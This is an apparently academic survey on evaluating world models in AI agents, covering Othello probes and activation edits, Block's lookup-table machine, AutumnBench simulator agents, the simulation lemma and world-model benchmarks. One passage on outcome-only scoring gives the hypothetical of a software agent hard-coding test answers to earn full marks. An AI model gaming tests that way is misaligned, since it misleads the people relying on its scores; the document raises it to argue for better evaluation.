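The model predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly. The researchers then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of simulated galaxies and got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

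This comparison favours the second model, which received the planet's mass directly. The orbit model had little chance to learn that mass, because it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. That could explain some of the orbit model's errors in the size of the force, but it doesn't explain why the formulas failed to show the force falling with the square of the distance.

The force task is an example of what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Where an ordinary probe reads a network's activations, this one repeatedly trains the model on small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, and checks how it generalizes to new cases. If the model has learned the state, it should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same state, and often different answers to sequences that lead to different states.

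They also tried this on the board game Othello, where a state is an arrangement of the board. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on game transcripts scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. So learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board in new tasks. The trained transformer tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, and predicting legal moves doesn't require telling those boards apart.

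A poor result is ambiguous, because further training changes the network and may not draw on something it had already learned. But networks that did better on these measures also did better when they learned new tasks based on the Othello board, such as judging which player had more pieces. This supports WorldTest's use of an altered or extended task, since checking only for accurate orbits or legal moves would not have revealed the problem.

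### Behaviour is more than the final answer

An agent's behaviour includes everything it does to reach its answer. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that most evaluations of AI agents look only at outcomes, and that different strategies can lead to the same outcome. They give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. Similarly, one software agent might fix a bug properly while another hard-codes the answers to the tests, and both would get full marks.

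They express the problem formally. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be a property that the examiner cares about, such as the strategy the agent uses. The score does not identify the property if there are two policies with

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \ne \phi(\pi_B).$$

In Cherep and colleagues' usage, a behavioural test adds a second measure, based on the agent's sequence of actions, that does separate the two.

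By this standard, AutumnBench mostly scores outcomes, since an agent that lights the lamp by pressing aimlessly earns as much as one that does it deliberately. WorldTest's formal definition would allow a finer score. For example, an examiner could count unnecessary actions, or start the agent from several different states and check whether it adapts its plan. Warrier and colleagues analysed resets and repeated actions from the interaction phase, but these did not affect the scores.

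Cherep and colleagues cite a comparison, in simulated walking robots, between controllers trained by reinforcement learning and a simple controller that moves the legs in a fixed rhythm without using sensors. The simple controller was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse and the simple one kept walking. The benchmark scores had not shown that only the trained controllers relied on their sensors. Robustness alone was not evidence of a world model either, since the simple controller took in no information about its surroundings.

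Scoring strategy as well as success requires the examiner to decide in advance which patterns of action indicate understanding. An agent with an unfamiliar but effective method could then lose points, much as a capable agent can on a test that requires a particular format. It is safer to keep success as the main score and publish the action records beside it, so that other researchers can check whether agents with equal scores solved the problem in the same way.

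## The case for looking inside

Even a detailed record of an agent's actions contains only outputs, and any finite set of outputs is compatible with many internal mechanisms. Two agents could take the same steps and give the same answers in every test, yet work so differently that they would disagree on the next problem. This is a reason to examine an agent's mechanism when trying to predict its behaviour in untested situations.

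### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made an extreme version of this argument. He imagined programmers giving a machine a list of every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and types its next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, matching the whole exchange so far. The machine would pass any one-hour test of conversation, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the intelligence in its replies was that of its programmers.

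Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His argument excludes only one kind of mechanism, and he didn't claim that all intelligent beings must work alike. He would have accepted Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent.

A similar table for the lamp world would be tiny, because a four-step test allows only 16 sequences of pressing and waiting. An agent could store what the lamp does in each and answer every four-step prediction question without knowing a general rule, but it couldn't predict step 5. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude this kind of agent, because it shows only that a successful policy contains the environment's rules, and a large enough table contains them too.

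The usual objection is that such a machine would be too large to build. Block himself roughly estimated 100 sentences an hour, with $10^{15}$ sensible options for each, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a logically possible machine is enough to refute.

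That answer is less useful to an examiner, who only tests agents that someone can build. On a 16 × 16 AutumnBench grid, an agent has 261 possible inputs at each step (four arrow keys, 256 cells to click and a no-op), so a complete table of 10-step runs would need about $10^{24}$ rows. No agent could fill it by exploring, and nobody could fill it in advance for an environment the designers had kept private.

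Another reply is that a fair test should have no fixed length, because any list eventually runs out. Block pointed out that people can't keep talking forever either. Saying that a person could go on indefinitely with unlimited memory and no boredom concedes his point, because it appeals to the person's internal mechanisms. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response, rejects his conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

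A complete lookup table would be too large to build, but an agent could still lack a general rule. It might instead rely on thousands of narrow rules that each work in most familiar cases. Such an agent would be small enough to build and could pass many tests. Researchers found something like this in a network trained on Othello games.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours on the board, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

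*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, and the network had to predict the next one. It received no rules and no picture of the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

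They then looked for the board inside the network using probes, which are simple functions trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Their probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind of probe across all layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
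|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (two layers) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on a network with random weights, so training must have made the board easier to read. This control is important because a flexible probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves in the activations, in which case the knowledge would be in the probe rather than the network.

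Finding the board in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations in the middle of a prediction. They chose a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square, and changed the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe reported $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers also use unedited information about the original board.

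Suppose the player to move has a disc on B2, the opponent has one on C2, and D2 is empty. Playing D2 is legal because it traps the disc on C2. If the researchers edit C2 to the player's colour, D2 no longer traps anything in that row. A network that uses the decoded board should then stop predicting D2, unless another line makes it legal, even though the list of moves the network received hasn't changed.

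The network's predictions mostly followed the edited board. Li and colleagues compared the predictions with the legal moves on $B'$ and counted the missing and extra moves. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is strong evidence that the network uses the board, since it could not have seen those positions in training.

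### What the first probe missed

Because linear probes did poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which determines the legal moves. The same black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" each turn.

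With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for black and white. Editing also became simpler. Adding a single direction to the activations could turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", which left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc the same way left 0.02 errors.

A failed probe therefore shows only that the researcher didn't find a property in the form they looked for. A successful probe can also mislead. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) discuss Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment in which a computer made of falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. A researcher might probe a network and find the position of every domino. But a particular domino may stay up because 641 is prime, and a list of positions doesn't contain that explanation. Gupta and Pruthi say researchers tend to probe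 for the states that seem meaningful to people.

Examiners who judge behaviour face a similar problem, because they choose which questions to ask. A WorldTest examiner who never hides the lamp in a recording won't find out whether the agent can predict it. But unlike the Othello probes, a behavioural test doesn't require the examiner to guess how the agent encodes the answer.

### A board built from many small rules

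Later work complicated the idea that the Othello network had learned the rules of the game. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule that researchers found in the network in 2024. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't check who owned those discs. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved and C4 didn't, the move captures nothing in that row, and the rule marks C4 wrongly. Other rules then have to correct the error. A person would instead apply one principle about trapped discs everywhere on the board.

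Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network uses more than one method. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves before the layer where a probe could read the whole board correctly. A shortcut is plausible at that stage, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Yet editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors per position. The network therefore seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

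A network that tracks an Othello board with many separate rules is often called a "bag of heuristics", but that label doesn't settle whether it has a world model. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't update a stored board move by move, because that would take as many layers as there are moves. The network has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so using many rules in parallel, which together are extremely accurate, may be the only practical way for it to track the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and treats such results as evidence that language models learn the rules of a system "rather than merely memorizing patterns".

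That conclusion seems too strong given the individual rules, because a collection of local rules can be accurate in ordinary games and still fail on unusual combinations or be of little use in a new task. Vafa and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their Othello network tended to confuse boards that allow the same moves. Kumar and colleagues also give the example of a language model, Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 comes to about 92.

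Other networks look beyond the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess program. They found that it internally represents future optimal moves, and that in some positions these representations are crucial to its choice of move. It would be hard to distinguish this from very good pattern matching by testing only which moves the network chooses.

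### When decoded information counts as a world model

Researchers can read something from almost any large network, so they need a standard for which findings are interesting. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed one that requires more than perfect performance. They note that a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by looking up the move sequence in a table, and it would seem unhelpful to say that such a program had a model of the game.

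Their definition starts with a world $W$, such as a living room, and an observation function $\alpha$ that turns it into input data, such as the camera images of a robot vacuum cleaner. The network's early layers, $f_1$, turn the input into activations, and its later layers, $f_2$, turn the activations into an output, such as commands to the motors. The activations contain a world model $M$, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, if there are two simple functions $\varphi$ and $g$ for which

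$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

for every state $w$ of the world. In other words, someone who read the position from the activations with the probe $g$ would get the same answer as someone who worked it out from the room itself with $\varphi$.

If $g$ could be any function, it could do all the work itself, so it has to come from a class chosen in advance, such as linear functions. Three further conditions exclude other trivial cases:

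| Condition | What it requires | In Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gives $M$ directly from the input | A simple readout of the move list doesn't give the discs' colours |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gives $M$ directly from the output | A simple readout of the predicted moves doesn't give the board |
| Causal | $M$ determines at least some aspect of the output | Editing the decoded board changes the predicted moves |

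The "learned" condition rules out some successful probes. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that a linear function of the move list is enough to determine which Othello squares are occupied. By the newer definition, a linear probe that finds the empty squares hasn't found anything the network learned, though one that finds the colours may have. Statistics about which words occur together also contain rough geographic information, so someone who reads the locations of cities from a language model's activations still has to show that the network did more than pass these statistics on.

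The "causal" condition excludes information that the network contains but doesn't use. The activations might have two parts, one that encodes the board and another that supplies everything the later layers need. A probe of the first part would succeed even if the board had no effect on any prediction. A linear probe has thousands of activations to choose from, so it will often find some simple fact about the world that the network doesn't use. Researchers can rule this out by editing the activations and checking whether the predictions change, but not by making the probe more accurate.

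Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require $M$ to determine only some aspect of the output, because a complete explanation of a system like ChatGPT seems out of reach. They also allow a world model to be approximate and "local", meaning it works only for some kinds of input. A network can therefore meet the definition and still rely partly on heuristics, as the Othello network does.

The definition has a larger gap when used to test agents, because it covers the present state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. In POMDP terms, a network can meet it by tracking the state, $S$, without representing the transition function, $T$. For example, a network could accurately record whether the lamp is lit without containing the rule that pressing the button lights it. The Othello network goes further, because tracking the colours requires some information about how each move changes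 them. In general, though, much of what AutumnBench is meant to test remains unknown after a probe finds the current state.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two real networks that had the same outputs but different internals, whereas Block's machine was imaginary and the Othello work examined networks trained in only one way. Each of the two networks draws one image by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The finished image therefore shows the network's response to every input in its domain.

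One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced a new generation by varying the networks that generated them. Users had no set target, and over many generations they arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights and used the standard training method, gradient descent, to make it reproduce the picture, which it did almost exactly.

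Each internal unit's response is also an image, so the researchers could see how the two networks built up the picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network drew the two sides separately and produced a symmetric pattern only in its final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and "entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other.

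They also varied the weights one at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some single weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while it still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture. The Picbreeder network would be a much easier starting point for turning the skull into a different face.

The researchers tested whether the trained network would look as orderly as the Picbreeder network if they examined combinations of units instead of single ones. They looked at the main patterns of variation across units and moved the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways.

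It is less clear how far the result extends, because the main comparison covers only one small image, with two more in an appendix. People also chose the Picbreeder network's ancestors because their images looked interesting, which may favour regular structure, whereas nothing in the second network's training rewarded symmetry. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself. In earlier work, the evolutionary method behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when researchers gave it a target image instead of letting people choose freely.

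Kumar and colleagues rely on indirect evidence for large language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but failed every time with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that it didn't have one general way of adding. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether GPT-4 had a more unified method or simply covered more cases, and they leave open whether more data eventually leads to a unified method.

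Someone who judges by outputs can reply that the skull networks do behave differently once the test is broad enough. The difference shows when someone changes the networks' weights, and it should also show when the networks have to learn another image. Vafa and colleagues' method of training a model on small new tasks is designed to reveal this kind of difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes a gap between representations that agree on everything observed but disagree under intervention. Altering the test environment can expose some of these disagreements, but an examiner can't try every alteration, and looking inside the network may suggest which ones to try.

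### Whether an edit lasts

The Othello edits affected only the next move. An agent that plans several steps ahead must base each prediction on the last, so an internal correction is of limited value if it disappears after one step. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how long corrections last in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, three models that generate an environment step by step and feed their own output back in. The tasks were Crafter, a survival game; Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game.

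Each model first made four predictions by itself, during which it could drift from the real game. At the next step, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those the real observation would have produced. They then let the model run alone for eight more steps and compared it with an unedited copy that received the same actions and the same random noise. In one CoinRun example, the edit raised STORM's accuracy in depicting the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so the edit's advantage had shrunk from about 24 percentage points to about 9.

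The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The last column is for edits that had to work without the real observation, and shows the best of the ten kinds of editor the researchers fitted, some based on probes. The three tasks use different measures of accuracy, so gains are comparable only within a task.

| Task | Model | Real activations: edited step | Real activations: next eight steps | Best fitted edit: next eight steps |
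|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | DIAMOND | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| Crafter | DreamerV3 | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Crafter | STORM | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| Cartpole | DIAMOND | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| Cartpole | DreamerV3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| Cartpole | STORM | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| CoinRun | DIAMOND | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| CoinRun | DreamerV3 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| CoinRun | STORM | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

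Inserting the real activations improved later predictions in all nine cases, so the edits had an effect beyond a single step. In six cases, the average later gain was smaller than the gain at the edited step. A model may still use the information even if the effect fades, because in DreamerV3 and STORM the edit left the model's memory of earlier steps unchanged, and that memory could bring the old error back.

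The fitted edits were much less reliable. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 did worse on new episodes than on the ones used to tune them, and 25 went from helping to harming. One of the probe-based editors lowered DIAMOND's later accuracy in Crafter by 1.06 points. Being able to read a property from a network therefore doesn't guarantee being able to correct it.

Yao and colleagues also traced which parts of the model's state carried the effects of an edit forward, by restoring one part at a time to its unedited value. In DIAMOND, most of the lasting effect passed through the newest frame. In DreamerV3 it passed through the recurrent memory, and in STORM through both the current state and the stored history. They then trained one of the editors to improve the next four predictions instead of the current one. This version beat the original in three of nine cases at the edited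 step, but in six of nine between steps 17 and 24.

### What each method can answer

Suppose that the timer rule governs the lamp, and a researcher has access to the activations of a network that has explored it. The researcher could ask four different questions:

| Method | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Does the agent succeed at this task? | Does it predict that the lamp will light at step 12? |
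| Probe | Do the activations contain a chosen property in a simple form? | Can a linear function read how many steps remain until the next flash? |
| Edit | Does the next output depend on that property? | If the researcher lowers the count by one, does the network predict the flash a step early? |
| Edit followed by several predictions | Does the change carry forward? | Do the later flashes also move a step earlier? |

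Only the behavioural test works without access to the agent's activations. The two kinds of edit also depend on behaviour, because the researcher judges them by how the outputs change. Looking inside therefore supplements output testing.

Ying and colleagues recommend combining behavioural tests with checks of the agent's internal model. They suggest reading the rules when an agent stores them as a program, probing the layers of a neural network, and asking a language model how the game works. They would repeat these checks as the agent plays, to see how its model changes with new evidence. They acknowledge that researchers still lack good measures of how well an agent has inferred the hidden rules, as opposed to how well it performs.

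Combining behavioural tests with inspection of the network is most useful when an agent fails. If editing the activations shows that the network tracks the timer correctly and uses it to predict the lamp, a failed planning task points to a problem with choosing actions. If researchers can't find the timer in the activations, the agent may never have learned the rule, or they may have looked for it in the wrong form.

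## When good predictions and good actions come apart

An agent that has learned how the lamp's timer works still has to use that knowledge to choose a picture, report a change or plan a sequence of actions. A behavioural score measures the knowledge and the skill of using it together, so a low score may mean the agent lacks only one of them. An examiner can find out how much the skill matters by giving an agent perfect knowledge of the environment and seeing how many points it still loses.

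### An agent with the true simulator

Warrier and colleagues built an agent like this for AutumnBench. It can run each environment's own program, so it doesn't need to learn the rules, but it still scored below people on all three tasks. The table shows how it answers and where it can go wrong.

| Task | What the agent does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Replays the recorded actions and picks the option closest to the result | A random environment may turn out differently in the replay |
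| Change detection | Runs the old and new rules with the same random actions and reports the first difference | The actions may not trigger the change, or chance may produce an earlier difference |
| Planning | Searches for the shortest sequence that reaches the goal, with depth and breadth capped at 10 | The goal may lie outside the search |

To allow for randomness, the agent repeats each procedure 10,000 times and combines the results.

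In the 26 environments without randomness, a replay should reproduce the final frame exactly, so the agent should get those prediction problems right. The random environments are harder. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at the start and then keeps its colour. If the lamp is red in the recording but hidden in the last frame, a person would answer "red", while about half of the agent's replays would end with a green lamp.

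Elsewhere in their paper, Warrier and colleagues give a better method, which is to keep only the replays that match the visible part of the recording. Their description of the simulator agent doesn't include this step. Even this method can fail if the agent applies it crudely. Suppose a cell moves in one of four random directions at each step. A person can just look at where the cell is now, but the agent needs a replay that reproduces its path. There are about a million possible paths in 10 steps, so 10,000 replays have only a 1% chance of including the right one.

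In change detection, chance can make two runs differ before any rule has changed. If a faulty lamp lights after 70% of presses, two independent runs will disagree about the first press 42% of the time. An agent that reported this difference would usually be too early and score zero. Warrier and colleagues also describe a more careful rule, which compares how surprising an observation is with how surprising the model expects it to be:

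$$-\log \hat p(x_t \mid \text{past}) > \kappa\, \mathbb{H}[\hat p].$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model's prediction, $\mathbb{H}$ is its entropy (the expected surprise), and the designer chooses $\kappa$. For the faulty lamp, the expected surprise is 0.61 and the surprise of a dark lamp is 1.20. With $\kappa = 1.5$, the agent would report a change the first time the lamp stayed dark after a press. With $\kappa = 3$, it would keep waiting, so two agents with the same perfect model could give different answers.

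The planning search stops too soon for some goals. For example, moving an object across a 16 × 16 grid can take 15 keypresses. If the breadth limit restricts the agent to 10 actions from each state, the agent also ignores most of the 261 inputs available on that grid.

Warrier and colleagues call the simulator agent an upper bound on what any agent that predicts the next state could achieve in prediction and change detection, though only a reference point for planning. The upper bound is hard to reconcile with the agent's scores, because people beat it without access to the simulator. The 80th-percentile rule inflates the human scores somewhat, but the larger problem is the choice of solvers. Another program with the same simulator could do better by discarding replays that contradict the recording or by choosing actions likely to trigger the change. The agent's results therefore show only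 what these solvers achieve with perfect rules.

### Why random play seems to beat o3

The random agent, at the other extreme, uses no knowledge of the environment and picks among the four arrow keys, a click and a no-op. It averaged a 39.9% success rate on the planning goals, higher than o3's 32.6%, but never succeeded in 13 of the environments.

This doesn't show that o3 plans worse than chance, because the models' runs were much shorter than the random agent's. The random agent could take up to 1,000 steps and took 679 on average, while the models had no time limit but could quit. On a 16 × 16 grid, each observation lists 256 colour names, each at least one token (a word or part of a word). The full history of an o3 run, including exploration, averaged about 46,600 tokens, enough for at most about 180 such observations.

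Shorter runs greatly reduce the success rate of an agent that relies on luck. If it has the same chance of success at every step and succeeds 40% of the time within 1,000 steps, it will succeed only about 5% of the time within 100. A fair comparison would give every agent the same number of steps, or show how each agent's success rate rises with more steps.

### How errors in a model affect plans

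The simulator agent has a perfect model but a limited planner. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, covers the opposite case, in which the planner is perfect but the model is slightly wrong.

Suppose that for every state and action, the model puts at most a share $\epsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Over $H$ steps, an imagined run and a real one then diverge with a probability of at most $H\epsilon$. The model's estimate of any plan's chance of success is therefore wrong by at most $H\epsilon$. In the worst case, it underrates the best plan by this amount and overrates a poorer one by the same amount, so

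$$P_{\text{best}} - P_{\text{chosen}} \le 2H\epsilon.$$

With an error of 1% per step, the model's estimate of a 10-step plan's chance of success can be off by up to 10 percentage points. It may predict 85% both for the best plan, which actually succeeds 95% of the time, and for a plan that succeeds only 75% of the time. The agent could then pick the worse plan and lose 20 percentage points. At 50 steps, the possible loss reaches 100 percentage points, so the lemma guarantees nothing. If the agent receives a reward at every step, the possible loss grows with the square of the number of steps, because an early error can affect all later rewards.

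For the simulator agent, $\epsilon$ is zero, so a perfect planner would lose nothing. The points the agent loses on achievable goals come from its search.

Planners can also make a model's errors worse, because they tend to select plans that the model overrates. Suppose that 100 plans each succeed half the time, and a model misjudges each by a random amount of up to 10 percentage points. The planner will pick the plan with the highest rating, probably close to 60%, but that plan will still succeed only half the time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that improving a model's average accuracy doesn't prevent catastrophic failures in the cases an optimiser selects.

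### Errors that never affect a decision

The simulation lemma shows that small errors do limited harm, but it doesn't follow that large errors do a lot. Yu and colleagues draw on an older idea called value equivalence, which treats two models as equal if they lead to the same estimates of value. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, which says how good it is to be in each state, the estimate is

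$$(\mathcal{B}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

This is the expected immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the next state $s'$, discounted by $\gamma$ because it comes later. Two models are equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they give the same result for every combination.

Suppose a door leads with equal probability to a kitchen worth 4 points or a study worth 8. A model predicts that the door always leads to a hall worth 6 points. It gets the next room wrong every time, but its estimate of the door's value is correct because the average of 4 and 8 is 6. If the goal changes so that the hall is worth 10 points and the other rooms nothing, an agent planning with the model would choose the door, even though it is now worth nothing.

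The more policies and value functions a test includes, the fewer of a model's errors are harmless. If the test includes all of them, only a model with the correct probabilities passes. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that an agent has to explore more when it hasn't been given a goal.

In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to models that predict text environments. They recorded an action from the real environment and measured how much more or less likely a fixed reference agent would be to take it after reading the predicted text. Researchers usually check whether such a model predicts the next text exactly, which counts every wrong word as a failure. With the new measure, a wrong review count in an online shop might not affect the score, but a missing "buy" button would.

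They then trained models to keep this difference small. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, and TextWorld, a set of text games, the training improved long-term agreement with the real environment in several settings, most clearly in WebShop. Exact prediction held steady or improved in three of four settings, and planning improved modestly. However, the measure depends on the reference agent, so an error that this agent ignores could still mislead another agent that reads the page differently.

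### Testing a generated world by its usefulness

A video generator can produce convincing images and still be a poor guide to action. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a video in which a glass shatters before anything hits it. A planner could ignore a blurred texture but not a mistake about cause and effect.

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) judged generators by whether they helped an agent succeed. The agent proposes several plans, the generator produces images of where each would lead, and the agent carries out the most promising one and plans again. The tasks, all in simulators, were to recognise a partly hidden object, find the place shown in a photograph, answer questions about a building, and move objects with a robot arm.

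Better-looking images did not reliably lead to more success. Success on the recognition task was more closely related to controllability, which Zhang and colleagues measured by comparing the images predicted for an action with those that followed it. Without a generator, an agent based on a vision-language model succeeded 50.3% of the time. With Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters, it succeeded 58.3% of the time. Training Wan2.1 further on actions and the resulting views raised this to 62.6%. With SVD, a generator about a tenth the size, the agent reached 61.0% after the same kind of training.

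These results show that predicting the effect of an action matters more than producing an attractive frame. Prediction is still important, because controllability measures how accurately a generator predicts. The extra training used the same simulator as the test, though in different buildings, so familiarity with that kind of scene may explain part of the gain. On tasks that required moving objects, the best generator raised success from 44.5% to only 46.5%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modelling contact and the robot's movements.

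The results also depended heavily on which agent used the generator. The table compares a simple rule-based agent with the vision-language model, each with and without the retrained SVD.

| Agent | Generator | Recognition | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | none | 39.0% | 2.1% |
| Rule-based | SVD | 60.6% | 20.8% |
| Vision-language model | none | 50.3% | 35.4% |
| Vision-language model | SVD | 61.0% | 43.1% |

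Navigation with the same generator succeeded about twice as often when the vision-language model proposed the plans. Simulating more possible futures also raised recognition success with SVD, from 53.4% with an average of 3 simulations per episode to 61.0% with 11. An evaluator who saw only one of these success rates could easily mistake better planning for a better world model.

Other work on robots also suggests that predictions that look better are not always more useful. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited improvement on measures specific to robots. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls visual plausibility "only a weak proxy for control utility".

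### When the planner misreads the model

Accurate predictions don't help if the planner uses a poor measure to compare them. LeWorldModel, a small model that controls simulated robots from images, converts each image into a list of numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. Its planner chooses the actions whose predicted numbers are closest to those of the goal image. But images of two places on opposite sides of a wall may have similar numbers even though the route between them is long. The planner may then send the robot to the wrong side of the wall.

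To correct this, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, trained the model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions and to estimate whether the robot could get from one state to another within a given number of steps. The planner could use this estimate as well as the distance to the goal. The table compares this model with one that received extra training by the original method.

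| Task | Extra training, original method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |

The gains on Reacher and Cube are smaller than the typical variation between groups of test episodes, but the gain on Wall is far larger.

The researchers also tested a change to the planner alone. With the same retrained model, using the new estimate in the planner raised success from 93.2% to 98.0% on TwoRoom and from 81.2% to 87.2% on Reacher. The model's predictions were the same in both conditions, so the gains came from how the planner used them.

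Prediction errors were still part of the problem on Wall. With the original planner, training on longer predictions alone raised success from 52.8% to 69.6%, learning what the robot could reach alone raised it to only 60.0%, and doing both raised it to 74.8%. A model can be accurate one step ahead and still be unreliable over a whole plan, which is consistent with the factor $H$ in the simulation lemma.

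### Does learning to predict improve actions?

Some researchers train language-model agents to predict what the environment will show next, hoping this will help the agents act better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked whether the gains come from better predictions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, in ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin.

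One version of the model earned a reward for predictions that resembled the true next observation. For a second version, the reward compared its predictions with an observation from an unrelated moment. A third version's reward depended only on a virtual coin toss. The table gives the results when the agent could see a list of available actions.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
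|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on true observations raised the success rate on a single attempt by 25.8 percentage points, but training on mismatched observations raised it by 23.1 and the coin toss by 18.9. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require correct information about the environment. When Che and colleagues removed the list of actions, the model trained on true observations succeeded least often, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for the coin toss.

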